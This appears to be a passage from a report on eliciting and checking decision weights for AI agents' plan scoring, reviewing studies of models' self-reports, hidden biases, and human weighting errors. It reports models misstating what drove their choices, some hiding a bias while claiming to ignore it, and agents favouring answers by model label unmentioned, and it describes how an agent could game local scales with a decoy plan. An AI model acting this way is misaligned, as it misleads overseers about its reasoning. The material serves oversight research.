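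When both options had the same level on a criterion, that criterion could not have affected the choice. In three of the eight combinations of model and setting, the models also gave such criteria a positive score almost 90% of the time, averaging about 0.3. They seem to have been partly rating how important the criterion is in general, rather than how much it affected that choice.

### How far to trust the inferred driver

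The inferred driver is also an estimate, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the model's report was wrong. When two criteria contribute almost equally, a small error in either coefficient can change which one ranks first. Freedman and Toni sorted the choices by the gap between the two largest contributions, this time counting only contributions toward the option the model chose. The model named a different criterion from the inferred driver 42.0% of the time in the quarter with the smallest gaps and 11.0% of the time in the quarter with the largest. Many of the mismatches were therefore close calls, though some occurred even where one criterion clearly dominated.

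The driver also depends on the form of the regression. The basic version treats a step from low to medium the same as a step from medium to high. A version with separate coefficients for one-step and two-step differences picked the same driver as the basic version in 95.8% of cases, and a more flexible one that looks up each combination of differences did so in 92.5%. The overall match with the models' reports barely changed.

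The best evidence for the inferred drivers comes from an experiment in which Freedman and Toni took 314 cases where the named criterion differed from the inferred one, and removed the information about one or the other. Removing the inferred driver changed the model's choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the named criterion. The regression was more often right about what mattered, but the models' own answers still carried some information. In another check, the researchers replaced a drug's durability with the symmetry of its packaging or the thickness of its label's border, and the models named these irrelevant criteria less than 0.5% of the time.

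Real plans would be much harder to analyse than these tables. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, point out that real options may differ in thousands of ways, so many explanations fit the same choices. A student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably likes the small classes, but Brown also comes first in the alphabet, and nothing in a standard statistical model makes the first explanation more likely than the second.

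Their remedy is to have a language model propose reasons for choosing each option, condense the reasons into a short list of named criteria, and fit the weights on those alone. The system can then show people what it inferred from their choices and let them correct it. In two experiments with about 450 people each, on moral dilemmas and films, restricting the analysis to the named criteria improved predictions of people's later choices, and people's corrections could improve the predictions further. The method of inferring weights on named criteria would carry over to an agent's plans, but asking the agent to correct the results would be less useful because its corrections would just be more self-reports.

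### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

Some weights express how much worse one kind of mistake is than another. A doctor who treats a missed disease as five times as bad as a false alarm will diagnose on weaker evidence than one who treats it as twice as bad. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) inferred these ratios for four models deciding whether patients had structural heart disease, diabetes, a fever or infant colic. Each model could answer yes, answer no or defer the decision.

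Here the choice depends on a probability as well as on the weights, so the researchers asked the model separately how likely each patient was to have the condition. If p is that probability, the expected costs are:

answering yes = (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

answering no = p × cost of a missed case

deferring = cost of deferral

If a missed case is five times as bad as a false alarm, yes is the better answer whenever the probability of disease is above one in six, or about 17%. If it is only twice as bad, the threshold is about 33%. A patient with a 25% chance of disease would get a yes under the first ratio and a no under the second. Yamin and colleagues searched for the weights on the two errors that made each model's decisions most likely, and compared them with the weights the model reported.

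All four models exaggerated how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm, compared with the ratio their decisions implied. GPT-5 also exaggerated the relative cost of deferring. The researchers then worked out which decision was best for every patient under each set of costs, given the model's own probabilities, and counted how often the model made that decision.

| Model | Costs reported for the condition in general | Costs reported for the particular patient | Costs inferred from decisions |
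|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did worse than the one-in-three rate expected from random guessing among the three answers. Llama's costs for the particular patient matched its decisions about as well as the inferred costs did, though neither matched very well. The most extreme case was diabetes, where GPT-5 with minimal reasoning never made the decision its reported costs implied, while the inferred costs matched 98.6% of its decisions. That close match may reflect frequent deferral more than careful weighing, because the models almost always deferred in some settings, and a very low deferral cost is enough to fit a model that does so.

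The wording of the question also matters. The prompt asked what the relative costs "should be", but Yamin and colleagues describe the answers as the models' accounts of their own goals. A doctor could believe that a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm and still not practise that way. The table therefore measures the gap between the models' stated ideals and their conduct, and it may understate how well they could describe their conduct if asked directly. A score record can have the same ambiguity if its designer doesn't specify whether the weights column is for the weights the agent used or the ones it thinks it should use.

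Dictating the weights only partly solves this problem. When the researchers put specific costs in the prompt, the models' inferred ratios usually moved in the right direction, but often by too little or too much. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to land close to the target, but its ratio still moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings, compared with 25.0% with minimal reasoning. DeepSeek's ratio moved the wrong way most often. Under descriptive scoring, then, an agent can copy the overseer's weights into its record but use different ones to decide, a gap that binding scoring would close.

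Stating a probability in the prompt also changed the inferred costs, even when it was the model's own earlier estimate. The models became more decisive, as if the cost of deferring had risen. When the prompt included its own estimate, GPT-5 with high reasoning made choices consistent with a single set of costs in every case. A score record similarly presents an agent with estimates, so it may both make the agent's choices more consistent and change its weights. Weights inferred from choices an agent made without a record may therefore not apply once it has to keep one.

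### Influences that have no column

All of these comparisons take the list of criteria as given, but an agent may also favour a plan for a reason that isn't on the list. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested for such reasons in *Value Leakage* by changing one prompt detail that should not affect the answer.

In one task, the user asks for the most accurate possible estimate of an obscure quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentions a bet that sends money to a good cause if the estimate is above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Another version of the prompt swaps the causes. An unbiased model would give an estimate that benefits the good cause half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58%. Gemini and the Qwen models often stated in their reasoning that they were aiming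 for the good cause. The Claude models often stated that they were ignoring the bet, but revised the estimate until it benefited the good cause.

Another task is closer to an agent's ordinary work. Coding agents had to pick the best of four answers to each question in a file, with each answer labelled with the model that supposedly wrote it. One model had written all the answers, and the researchers shuffled the labels, so a fair grader would have picked each label 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's Claude Code picked the answer labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and the one labelled GPT-4o in 26%. The agents never mentioned the labels in their messages to the user. On a set of chat questions, telling the agents to load only the columns appropriate for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude Code, but not in OpenAI's Codex. Telling them to load only the questions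 and answers removed it in both.

The study's last main task asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities. GPT-5.5 tended to pick the activities it had earlier reported liking, with a correlation of .82 between how much it liked an activity and how often it picked it. When it was given a clock to use as a source of random numbers, the correlation fell only to .53, because it often read the time before deciding which option that time stood for. With a coin-flip tool, the correlation fell to .14. An agent that sets its weights after seeing the plans can similarly choose weights that favor the plan it already prefers, which is a good reason to fix the weights first.

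Betley and colleagues acknowledge that many of the biases are small and some of the tasks artificial. They also had to infer most of the values from the models' behaviour, so a model with little bias may just have weaker preferences about the outcome. But the results show a limit of the regression method, which can attribute choices only to the criteria it includes. If an agent prefers its developer's cloud service and that service is also fast, the regression will attribute the preference to speed. To find the real reason, a researcher has to suspect it and then change the provider's name while keeping everything else the same.

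When an agent works with others, a partner's wishes are one such influence. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) paired 800 agents running Llama-3.3-70B in a foraging game where places with more food carried a higher risk of attack. Each partner chose a place, the pair foraged at the midpoint, and both then rated their own responsibility for the result. The researchers inferred how much weight each player gave to the partner's expected preference as opposed to its own. The average weight was 0.21 for the agents and 0.34 for 764 people who had played the same game.

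People who gave their partners more weight also tended to be less self-serving in sharing out credit and blame. This link was weaker in the agents, and was no longer detectable when the researchers controlled for how far apart the partners' choices were. Okada and colleagues conclude that overseers should be cautious about relying on agents' self-reports. Their evidence is indirect, because the agents rated responsibility rather than reporting their weights. The agents also chose the midpoint of the rating scale 74% of the time, which left too little variation to detect a link easily.

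### How well people know their own weights

Psychologists were fitting regressions to the judgements of clinicians and other experts decades before anyone did so with language models. They often found that the experts relied on a few criteria but believed they used many. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued more broadly that people have little access to the causes of their own choices. In one example, shoppers comparing identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but no one mentioned its position when asked for a reason.

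Plunkett and colleagues cite two recent studies in which people reported their weights more accurately than earlier work had found. In one, by Adam Morris and colleagues, the correlation between reported and actual weights reached about .80. This is the highest figure Plunkett and colleagues know of for people, and their models came close to it after training. The comparison is loose because the tasks differed, but it suggests that an overseer who distrusts a model's reported weights should not accept a human expert's without checking either.

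### What a reported weight is evidence of

A reported weight is reasonable evidence of the direction of a preference and some evidence of which criteria matter most. It is poor evidence of how much of one criterion the agent will give up for another, and the choice between plan B and plan C depends on that trade-off. It may also describe the priorities the agent considers right, as in the diagnosis study, so a worrying weight is more informative than a reassuring one. If an agent reports a weight of 0.05 on recoverability, the overseer has a good reason to step in. A reported weight of 0.60 is much weaker evidence that the agent protected the data.

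Training models to report better is a promising remedy because it brought a large improvement that carried over to preferences nobody had trained. Plunkett and colleagues also consider it safer than training directly on a model's written reasoning, which could teach the model to hide things there. But nobody knows what the training changes. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses a possibility that Plunkett and colleagues also raise, that fine-tuning may have stored a fact about the model's preferences, which the model then looks up without observing its decision. A stored description that fits the model's usual choices could still be wrong about an unusual one, which is the kind an overseer most needs to understand. *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which trains models to report behaviours they learned in earlier training, leaves the same question open.

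*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) shows that prolonged fine-tuning on decisions, without any examples of reports, can make a model's self-reports accurate. During this training, the representation of the model's preferences moved to earlier layers of the network, where the parts that produce words may be able to use it. In models with accurate reports, the components that contributed to the decision overlapped more with those that contributed to the report. If these results hold outside the restricted setting of the experiments, an auditor with access to a model's internals could check whether a report draws on the same processing as the choice.

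A more practical difficulty is that the training needs correct answers. Plunkett and colleagues had them because they had invented the weights. For a working agent, an overseer would first have to infer the weights from its choices by regression, and would then already know the weights for that kind of choice. Training is therefore useful only if the improvement extends to tasks with too few choices to analyse. The third experiment supports this for other choices between two options with five listed criteria, but Plunkett and colleagues did not test other kinds of decision. Training a model to report five listed weights also gives it no practice at reporting an influence that nobody listed.

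## How do scales and ways of asking change the weights?

An overseer who distrusts the weights an agent reports can set the weights instead. But a weight of 0.60 on recoverability is meaningless until someone defines what recoverability scores of 0 and 1 stand for. People tend to overlook these definitions when they state weights, and the weights they state also depend on how the question is worded and which criteria are listed.

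### The same weights on a narrower scale

In the database example, the recoverability scale ran from 0% to 100%. Nobody would seriously propose a plan that could lose half the records, so an overseer might reasonably narrow the scale to run from 90% to 100%. Plan A, the staged copy, leaves 99% of the records recoverable, so its score falls from 0.990 to 0.9. Plan B, the direct switch, leaves 97% and falls from 0.970 to 0.7. If the weights stay the same, the totals are:

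plan A = 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.500 + 0.15 × 0.600 = 0.755

plan B = 0.60 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.833 + 0.15 × 0.800 = 0.748

Plan A now wins, although the plans and weights haven't changed. Each percentage point covers ten times as much of the new scale, so it counts ten times as much in the total. One point of recoverability now offsets almost 29 minutes of downtime or $400 in cost, up from just under three minutes or $40.

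To keep the original trade-offs, the weight on recoverability has to shrink with its scale. One-tenth of 0.60 is 0.06, and dividing 0.06, 0.25 and 0.15 by their sum gives weights of 0.130, 0.543 and 0.326. Plan B then leads again, by 0.805 to 0.585. The two sets of weights and scales express the same trade-offs, but a reviewer who saw the weight on recoverability drop from 0.60 to 0.130 might think the overseer had stopped caring about the data.

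The calculation can't show whether the original trade-offs were right. If the overseer never meant to accept them, a weight of 0.60 on the narrow scale may be closer to what they wanted.

### How far people adjust their weights

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, tested whether people make this correction themselves. Students weighted six criteria for choosing an apartment and six for siting a natural gas plant. The researchers then changed the range of one criterion in each problem, such as the number of break-ins a year, and asked for new weights. The instructions told the students to take ranges into account. Only one of the 40 new weights was correct. Nineteen moved in the right direction, 16 in the wrong direction and five stayed the same.

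The required changes were mostly between 0.01 and 0.05, so ordinary inconsistency could have hidden some real adjustment. A second experiment used a much simpler problem, in which three cars differed only in fuel economy and heaviness. Fuel economy ranged from 10 to 30 miles per gallon and had twice the weight of heaviness. When its range doubled to 20–60, the ratio of the weights should have risen from 2:1 to 4:1. In the group with the plainer instructions, 24 of 34 students answered that the weights should not change, and five gave the correct weights. The example is not ideal, because a driver saves more fuel by going from 10 to 30 miles per gallon than from 20 to 60, so a student who thought about fuel bills had some reason not to raise the weight.

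Later experiments compared ways of asking people for weights. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993), people adjusted their weights too little for the range under both methods tested, though the error was smaller with a regression procedure than when they stated ratios directly. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods. In direct importance rating, people rate how important each criterion is. In swing weighting, they judge how much an improvement from the bottom of one scale to the top is worth compared with the same improvement on another. In the trade-off method, they say how much of one criterion they would give up for a stated gain on another. Direct ratings did not change with the range. Weights from the other two methods did, but by less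 than the theory requires.

The range sensitivity index, which von Nitzsch and Weber devised, measures how much of the required adjustment people make. It uses the ratio of one weight to the sum of all the others:

range sensitivity index = actual change in the ratio / required change in the ratio

An index of 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment. When the recoverability scale narrows, the ratio of the weights should fall from 0.60 / 0.40, or 1.5, to 0.15, a drop of 1.35. If an overseer lowers the recoverability weight only to 0.40, the ratio falls to 0.67, a drop of 0.83. The index is then 0.83 / 1.35, or about 0.62.

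Monat lists the values that Fischer found for each method. Applied to the database example, with the weights on downtime and cost kept in proportion, they would have these effects:

| Way of asking | Index | Weight on recoverability after narrowing | Downtime that one percentage point offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0 | 0.600 | 28.8 minutes |
| Direct importance rating | 0.12 | 0.572 | 25.7 minutes |
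| Swing weights | 0.62 | 0.399 | 12.7 minutes |
| Trade-offs | 0.63 to 0.78 | 0.394 to 0.309 | 12.5 to 8.6 minutes |
| Full adjustment | 1 | 0.130 | 2.9 minutes |

The last column is only a rough guide, since Fischer studied other decisions. Even at the top of the range for trade-offs, one point of recoverability offsets three times as much downtime as the overseer originally accepted. The choice of plan is less sensitive to the size of the adjustment, because plan A led by so little on the narrow scale that even the small adjustment in the second row makes plan B win. Similarly, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt found that the students' revised weights gave a different best option from the correct weights in only three of 40 cases. Wrong weights are most harmful when the plans are close on a heavily weighted criterion.

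People may adjust their weights too little when the range changes because they already have a range in mind. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggested this, and an experiment by Beattie and Baron, which Monat describes, fits the idea. It was the only one of their six experiments to find an effect of range, and it used invented scales for leadership and interpersonal skills that participants couldn't relate to anything they knew. Goldstein, however, found that graduate students choosing apartments did adjust their weights as the range of rents varied, though Monat points out that Goldstein never checked whether they adjusted enough.

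The problem also appears outside the laboratory. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) mentions a wind farm study in which one stakeholder gave one point of public acceptance, on a ten-point scale, seven times the weight of a €117 million difference in investment costs. The stakeholder may have meant this, but a weight like that is worth checking with them.

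### Swing weighting step by step

Swing weighting puts the end points into the question. With the narrowed recoverability scale, an analyst would take the overseer through five steps.

1. Describe an imaginary plan that has the worst level on every scale. It leaves 90% of the records recoverable, takes the service down for 120 minutes and costs $1,000.

2. Ask which single criterion the overseer would most like to move from its worst level to its best. Suppose they choose recoverability, because going from 90% to 100% would protect 100,000 records in a database of a million customers.

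3. Ask which criterion they would improve next, and continue until all of them are in order. Suppose downtime comes second and cost third.

4. Give the first improvement 100 points and ask how many points each of the others deserves by comparison. Suppose the overseer gives 40 points for avoiding two hours of downtime and 10 for saving $1,000.

5. Divide each number by the total, 150. The weights are 0.667 for recoverability, 0.267 for downtime and 0.067 for cost.

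With these invented answers, plan A wins by 0.773 to 0.742, and one point of recoverability offsets 30 minutes of downtime. The analyst can check the result by asking whether the overseer would accept another 30 minutes of downtime to protect 10,000 more records. On the original 0–100% scale, the same trade-offs would require a weight of about 0.95 on recoverability, compared with the original 0.60.

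In the trade-off method, people make such a judgement directly. They might be asked how much downtime would make a plan that leaves 99% of the records recoverable as attractive as one that leaves 97% recoverable with 20 minutes of downtime. An answer of 80 minutes means that two percentage points of recoverable records are worth an hour of downtime. Weights from this method were slightly more sensitive to range than those from swing weighting, but the method has its own bias. Fischer found that it gave the most important criterion more weight than either of the other methods did.

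The starting point of the trade-off questions can also affect the weights. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, tested this on 336 people. They expected that building every question around the most important criterion would raise the weights of the most and least important criteria and lower those in between, and that building every question around the least important one would do the reverse. They found a significant anchoring effect, meaning that the starting point biased the answers. Using both criteria as starting points reduced the effect. The experiment covered only one decision problem, so the effect may be larger or smaller in others.

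### Fixed and local end points

Local scales, which run from the worst available option to the best, are the usual choice, but Monat argues against them with an example about cars. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and gives fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The Accord costs $16,100, the Saturn $16,000 and the Cavalier $15,900. On local scales from 0 to 10, this $200 range fills the whole price scale, so the Cavalier gets 10 for price and the Accord gets 0. The Cavalier wins with a total of 7.0, even though it beats the other two only on price. The Saturn gets 4.083. Monat prints 0.3 for the Accord, but the scores and weights in the table give 3.0, and the Accord is last either way.

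The Cavalier still wins under weights with a range sensitivity index of 0.62. Monat therefore recommends fixed scales, whose end points come from the buyer's wider experience. If $20,000 is a terrible price and $12,000 an excellent one, the three cars score between 4.875 and 5.125 on price, and the Accord wins. Monat's calculation mixes methods, because it leaves performance and style on local scales and changes the weights. But the Accord still wins with the original weights and fixed scales throughout, scoring about 5.52 against 4.98 for the Saturn and 4.92 for the Cavalier.

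Monat also ran experiments with cars, televisions and guitars. Forty-two students and staff at a US university weighted the criteria for three cars, once by direct importance on fixed scales and once by swing weighting on local scales. Everyone's totals ranked the Saturn above the Cavalier with the first method, but 14% ranked the Cavalier higher with the second. The difference between the methods was larger for two of the televisions, at 23%, and negligible for the guitars. In the car and television experiments, people whose two results disagreed had typically given price a swing weight of about a third, for a difference of $200 between cars or $19 between televisions, while people whose results agreed had typically given it about a tenth.

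These experiments support fixed scales less strongly than they appear to. Monat designed them around cases in which local scales were likely to fail, and decided in advance which product people ought to prefer. Someone who would rather have $100 than slightly better fuel economy and style isn't making a mistake by choosing the Cavalier. The comparison also changed the scales and the weighting method at the same time. Monat left swing weights on fixed scales for future work and suspected that this combination would correct for range twice. This seems mistaken because the swing question refers to whichever end points the scale has, and nothing else in the procedure adjusts the weights for them.

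There are reasonable arguments for local scales. Fischer argues that options can look almost identical on a wide scale, which makes local differences hard to judge. The original recoverability scale has this problem, since 0.970 and 0.990 look like the same score. The additive rule is also more likely to be valid over a narrower range, because the value of improving one criterion has less room to vary with scores on the others. If people adjusted their weights perfectly, both kinds of scale would lead to the same choice.

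Monat replies that people naturally compare options with others they know, not just with each other. When 42 people rated two restaurants, 88% said they had compared them with other restaurants they knew. But von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an "intuitive range" were no better than weights elicited over other ranges. Monat objects that von Nitzsch and Weber never asked people for their own extremes, so the disagreement is unresolved.

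The case for fixed end points is stronger for an agent's score record than for a car buyer, because the agent usually writes the list of plans. On a local scale, it can move the end points by adding one very bad plan, which may also reverse the order of the others. But someone still has to choose the fixed end points, and people differ a lot. Monat's participants put a terrible price for a family car anywhere from $22,000 to $60,000. Two overseers with the same weight on price but such different scales would make very different trade-offs. Existing requirements, such as the longest outage a service contract allows, are a better source of end points than anyone's imagination. A range of plausible outcomes is often enough, as long as the overseer answers the swing questions with those end points in view.

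### Splitting, equal weights and grouping

The list of criteria can change the weights even when every scale stays the same. Suppose an overseer splits downtime into disruption to customers and disruption to staff. Together, the two parts will probably get more weight than downtime did alone. This is called splitting bias. Marttunen and colleagues reviewed five experiments on it, and all five found it. It has appeared even when researchers told participants to avoid it.

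One explanation is that people start from equal weights and adjust them too little. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, built a model on this idea. In the database example, suppose the overseer's considered weights are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, but the overseer moves only halfway from equal weights toward them. With three criteria, downtime starts at 0.333 and ends at 0.292. If downtime is split into two criteria, each with a considered weight of 0.125, both start at 0.25 and end at 0.188, for a total of 0.375. The weight on recoverability falls from 0.467 to 0.425, although the overseer cares about the data as much as before.

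Jacobi and Hobbs asked employees of an electric utility to weight environmental and economic criteria for expanding the power system. Each person weighted the criteria both as a single list and arranged in groups. The differences between the two sets of weights fitted the model. However, splitting bias could also occur because people adjust too little for range. Each part of a divided criterion covers a smaller effect than the whole, and people may not lower its weight to match.

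Some of the older evidence came from averages, which can mislead. *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) points out that averages over large groups tend toward equal weights even when individuals have strong preferences. If half of a group weights two criteria 0.8 and 0.2, and the other half weights them 0.2 and 0.8, both averages are 0.5 even though nobody weighted the criteria equally. Jacobi and Hobbs avoided part of this problem by comparing two sets of weights from each person.

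Studies of real decisions provide little evidence that people are strongly drawn toward equal weights. Marttunen and colleagues analysed 61 studies of environmental and energy decisions. In the 96 sets of weights they used for this test, the lowest weight on a main criterion averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43, and only 5% of the sets were close to equal. This is evidence against the idea that people give every criterion the same weight. It is weaker evidence against a partial pull toward equal weights, because nobody knows how uneven the weights would have been without that pull.

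Grouping the criteria can prevent splitting bias, but it creates the opposite problem, in which criteria in larger groups get too little weight. Marttunen and colleagues call this asymmetry bias. It arises because the overseer divides the weight between the groups and then divides each group's share among its members. If a group of two criteria and a group of five both receive 0.50, each criterion in the first group might get 0.25 and each in the second 0.10. If all seven mattered equally, the larger group should have received 2.5 times as much weight as the smaller. In 71% of the 103 sets of weights that Marttunen and colleagues tested for this bias, criteria in the smallest group had a higher average weight than those in the largest, although some of the differences may reflect how important people really thought the criteria were.

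Long lists of criteria cause problems with either method. In the studies with more than 15 criteria, 71% of the weights were 0.05 or lower, and in three studies the five to eight least important criteria together weighed as much as the most important one. An overseer who lets an agent propose the criteria should therefore check whether several of them describe the same concern, and combine those that do before setting weights.

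### Scales and language models

No published study seems to have repeated the range experiments on language models by changing a criterion's range and asking for new weights, but several recent experiments show that models respond to the numbers on a scale in other ways.

*Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) gave model judges (language models that score other models' output) scales with unusual end points. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, 58.5% of the judgements were exactly 7.0, which is equivalent to only 80 on a 0–100 scale. On a scale from 1.3 to 2.04, the scores clustered at the top and at 2.00. The judges seem to have favoured familiar numbers as well as certain positions on the scale. An agent scoring plans from 0 to 1 might similarly favour 0.8 or 0.9 regardless of a plan's merits.

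More ordinary scales can also cause shifts. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) compared scales with 3, 5, 11 and 21 points, and scales centred on zero with scales that were not. It distinguishes changes in the converted score from changes in its meaning, such as from negative to neutral. Open models, which anyone can download and run, were less sensitive to the scale when they reasoned more. The study tested scores, not weights, so it cannot show whether a model would lower a weight if the weight's scale narrowed.

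Showing the options together can also change how ratings vary with the size of an outcome. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), models rated how they would feel about gains and losses from trading stocks. Each extra dollar changed the rating less than the one before when models saw one outcome at a time, but the ratings rose almost in a straight line when they saw the outcomes together. An agent that scores its plans one by one may therefore value the same ten minutes of downtime differently from an agent that scores them side by side.

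The trade-offs behind a model's choices also change with the prompt. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that models' sensitivity to price and quality changed depending on whether the prompt suggested buying for pleasure or for practical use. Larger models were not consistently more stable. Step-by-step reasoning did not reduce the effect on choices, and increased it in two of the Qwen models. Some of this is sensible, since a person buying a gift should perhaps care less about price. But for an overseer, it means weights from one kind of task may not apply to another, even when the criteria have the same names.

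### Asking for comparisons instead of numbers

Some designs avoid asking a model for weights directly. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) has a model decide which of two criteria matters more, and asks about each pair in both orders. If the answers disagree, the pair counts as a tie. This protects the result from a preference for whichever criterion comes first. Each accepted answer enters a table as a fixed ratio, and a standard calculation turns the table into weights.

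However, the method discards a lot of information. Suppose the fixed ratio is 2 and the model consistently ranks recoverability above downtime and downtime above cost. The weights will be 0.493, 0.311 and 0.196, whether recoverability matters slightly more than downtime or fifty times as much. Asking which criterion is more important also leaves out the end points, so it shares the weakness of a direct importance rating. An overseer could fix that by having the model compare improvements between stated levels.

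Asking a model how much more important one criterion is than another can also produce contradictions. If it rates recoverability as twice as important as downtime and downtime as three times as important as cost, it should rate recoverability as six times as important as cost. *CritLens* (2026) found that only 57.3% of the comparison tables its models produced met the usual requirements for consistency. Software can detect these contradictions, which is an advantage over a single list of weights, but a consistent table can still express the wrong trade-offs.

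Comparisons of whole outcomes have more encouraging results. In *LILO* (2025), a system that searches for good designs using feedback in plain language, a model either picked the better of two outcomes or scored each one from 0 to 1. The pairwise choices gave more reliable estimates of how good each outcome was. People also tend to be more consistent when they compare two things than when they rate each one. But these choices are useful only if they depend on the outcomes and not on the order in which the model sees them.

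### Clinic agents that rated and argued

Boresta and colleagues tested both ways of asking on language-model agents in healthcare. For the direct ratings, three agents running on Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, played an intake worker, a doctor or other provider, and a scheduler at an outpatient clinic. Each rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the provider's idle time and the provider's overtime from 1 to 9, and code divided each rating by the sum of the three to get weights.

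At first the agents' ratings changed in sensible ways. When the clinic's description showed an average wait 25 to 40 minutes longer, the agents raised their rating for waiting time by 0.5 to 0.7 points. When it showed a later hour and more overtime, they raised their rating for overtime by 1.7 to 3.0 points. In all 12 combinations of role and clinic condition, each agent also gave relatively more weight to the criterion its role emphasised than the other two agents did.

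The agents then had three rounds to revise their ratings. In one version they saw only each other's numbers, and in another they also exchanged reasons and objections. For comparison, code moved each rating 35% of the way toward the group average in each round.

| Ratings after three rounds | Role difference remained | Unclear | Role difference reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents exchanged numbers | 3 | 3 | 6 |
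| Agents exchanged arguments | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Code averaged the ratings | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging was bound to preserve the differences, because it brings the ratings closer together without changing their order. Its perfect result shows that agents can move towards agreement without losing the differences between their roles, but it isn't evidence of good judgement. Discussion didn't even reliably produce agreement. In the high-overtime condition, the agents' weights were about twice as far apart after discussion as before.

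Discussion also made the agents respond less to conditions at the clinic. The average increase in the waiting-time rating fell from 0.59 points to 0.29 after they exchanged numbers and to 0.19 after they exchanged arguments. In the later rounds of argument, about 96% of the valid turns cited another agent's point. Under the high-waiting condition, only 9% cited the average waiting time, the one fact the researchers had changed.

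The schedules depended on the agents' ratings and also on the scales, which none of the agents had rated. Boresta and colleagues divided total waiting time by 120 minutes, and idle time and overtime by 60 minutes each. With the average weights after argument in the high-waiting condition, the best schedule has 23 minutes of waiting, 25 of idle time and 16 of overtime. With the same weights but a divisor of 240 minutes for waiting time, the best schedule would have 72 minutes of waiting, 8 of idle time and no overtime.

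For the pairwise choices, the researchers used Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning mode off. Agents in the roles of patient, physician and operations manager chose between ways to run an emergency department, weighing shorter waits against fewer opening hours for a minor injuries unit. In new comparisons, the smaller model picked the first option 85% to 90% of the time and the larger one 69% to 82%. Each pair appeared in both orders, so consistent preferences would have given 50%.

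In six of 30 tests, the smaller model chose an option that was worse on both counts, always when the better option came second. The larger model passed all 30. Even so, the differences in waiting time and opening hours clearly improved predictions of new choices, compared with using order alone, in only two of the six combinations of model and role. Both models are small by current standards, and reasoning might reduce the bias, so the percentages may not apply to a leading agent, but the test is cheap to repeat on any agent.

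To handle uncertain weights, Boresta and colleagues also used a robust method that picks the option whose worst result across a range of plausible weights is best. Its choice differed from the one based on average weights in ten of 16 clinic comparisons and five of six emergency department comparisons. For the larger model's patient agent, the robust choice cut the minor injuries unit's opening hours by 18 a week and added about one minute to the average wait. The method protects only against weights inside the range, and if the range is very wide, the agent's preference has little effect on the decision. For the smaller model's patient and physician agents, the plausible weight on waiting time ranged from 0 to 1, so the robust choice was the same for both roles.

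## Can adding a plan reverse the order of the others?

Adding a plan can change the scores of existing plans, and sometimes their order, when the scores use local scales, whose end points depend on the current list. Decision analysts call it rank reversal when two plans swap places because someone added or removed a third.

Suppose plan A, the staged copy, and plan B, the direct switch, are the only plans for moving the database. The weights are still 0.60 for recoverability, 0.25 for downtime and 0.15 for cost. On local scales, plan A scores 1 on recoverability and 0 on the other two criteria, while plan B scores 0 on recoverability and 1 on the other two. Plan A leads 0.60 to 0.40.

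The agent then adds a new plan C (not the one in the earlier discussion of inferred weights), which leaves 89% of the records recoverable, takes the service down for 60 minutes and costs $400. It is no better than plan A or plan B on any criterion, so no sensible overseer would choose it. But adding it lowers the bottom of the recoverability scale to 89%, which raises plan B's recoverability score from 0 to 0.8.

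| | Only A and B listed | A, B and C listed |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverability scale | 97% to 99% | 89% to 99% |
| Plan A | 0.60 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.60 | 0.60 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.60 |
| Plan B | 0.60 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.40 | 0.60 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.88 |
| Plan C | | 0 |

Before plan C was added, plan A's lead of two percentage points covered the whole recoverability scale and was worth 0.60. With plan C, it covers a fifth of the scale and is worth 0.12, while plan B's advantage on downtime and cost is still worth 0.40. Any plan C with less than 96% of the records recoverable would have put plan B ahead, as long as it didn't also widen the other two scales.

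Adding another bad plan can restore the original order. If the agent adds a plan D that leaves 97% of the records recoverable, causes 420 minutes of downtime and costs $2,200, the downtime and cost scales widen, and plan A leads again by 0.96 to 0.88.

Scales with fixed end points prevent a new plan from reversing the order of the others. On the scales in the report's first score table, plan A gets 0.809 and plan B gets 0.910, with or without plan C, which gets 0.749. Moving an end point can still reverse the order. Plan A had a narrow lead on the 90–100% recoverability scale, but if someone extends that scale down to 80% to include plan C without changing the weights, plan B leads by 0.838 to 0.785. It would be safer to give plan C a score of 0 or reject it.

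### The analytic hierarchy process

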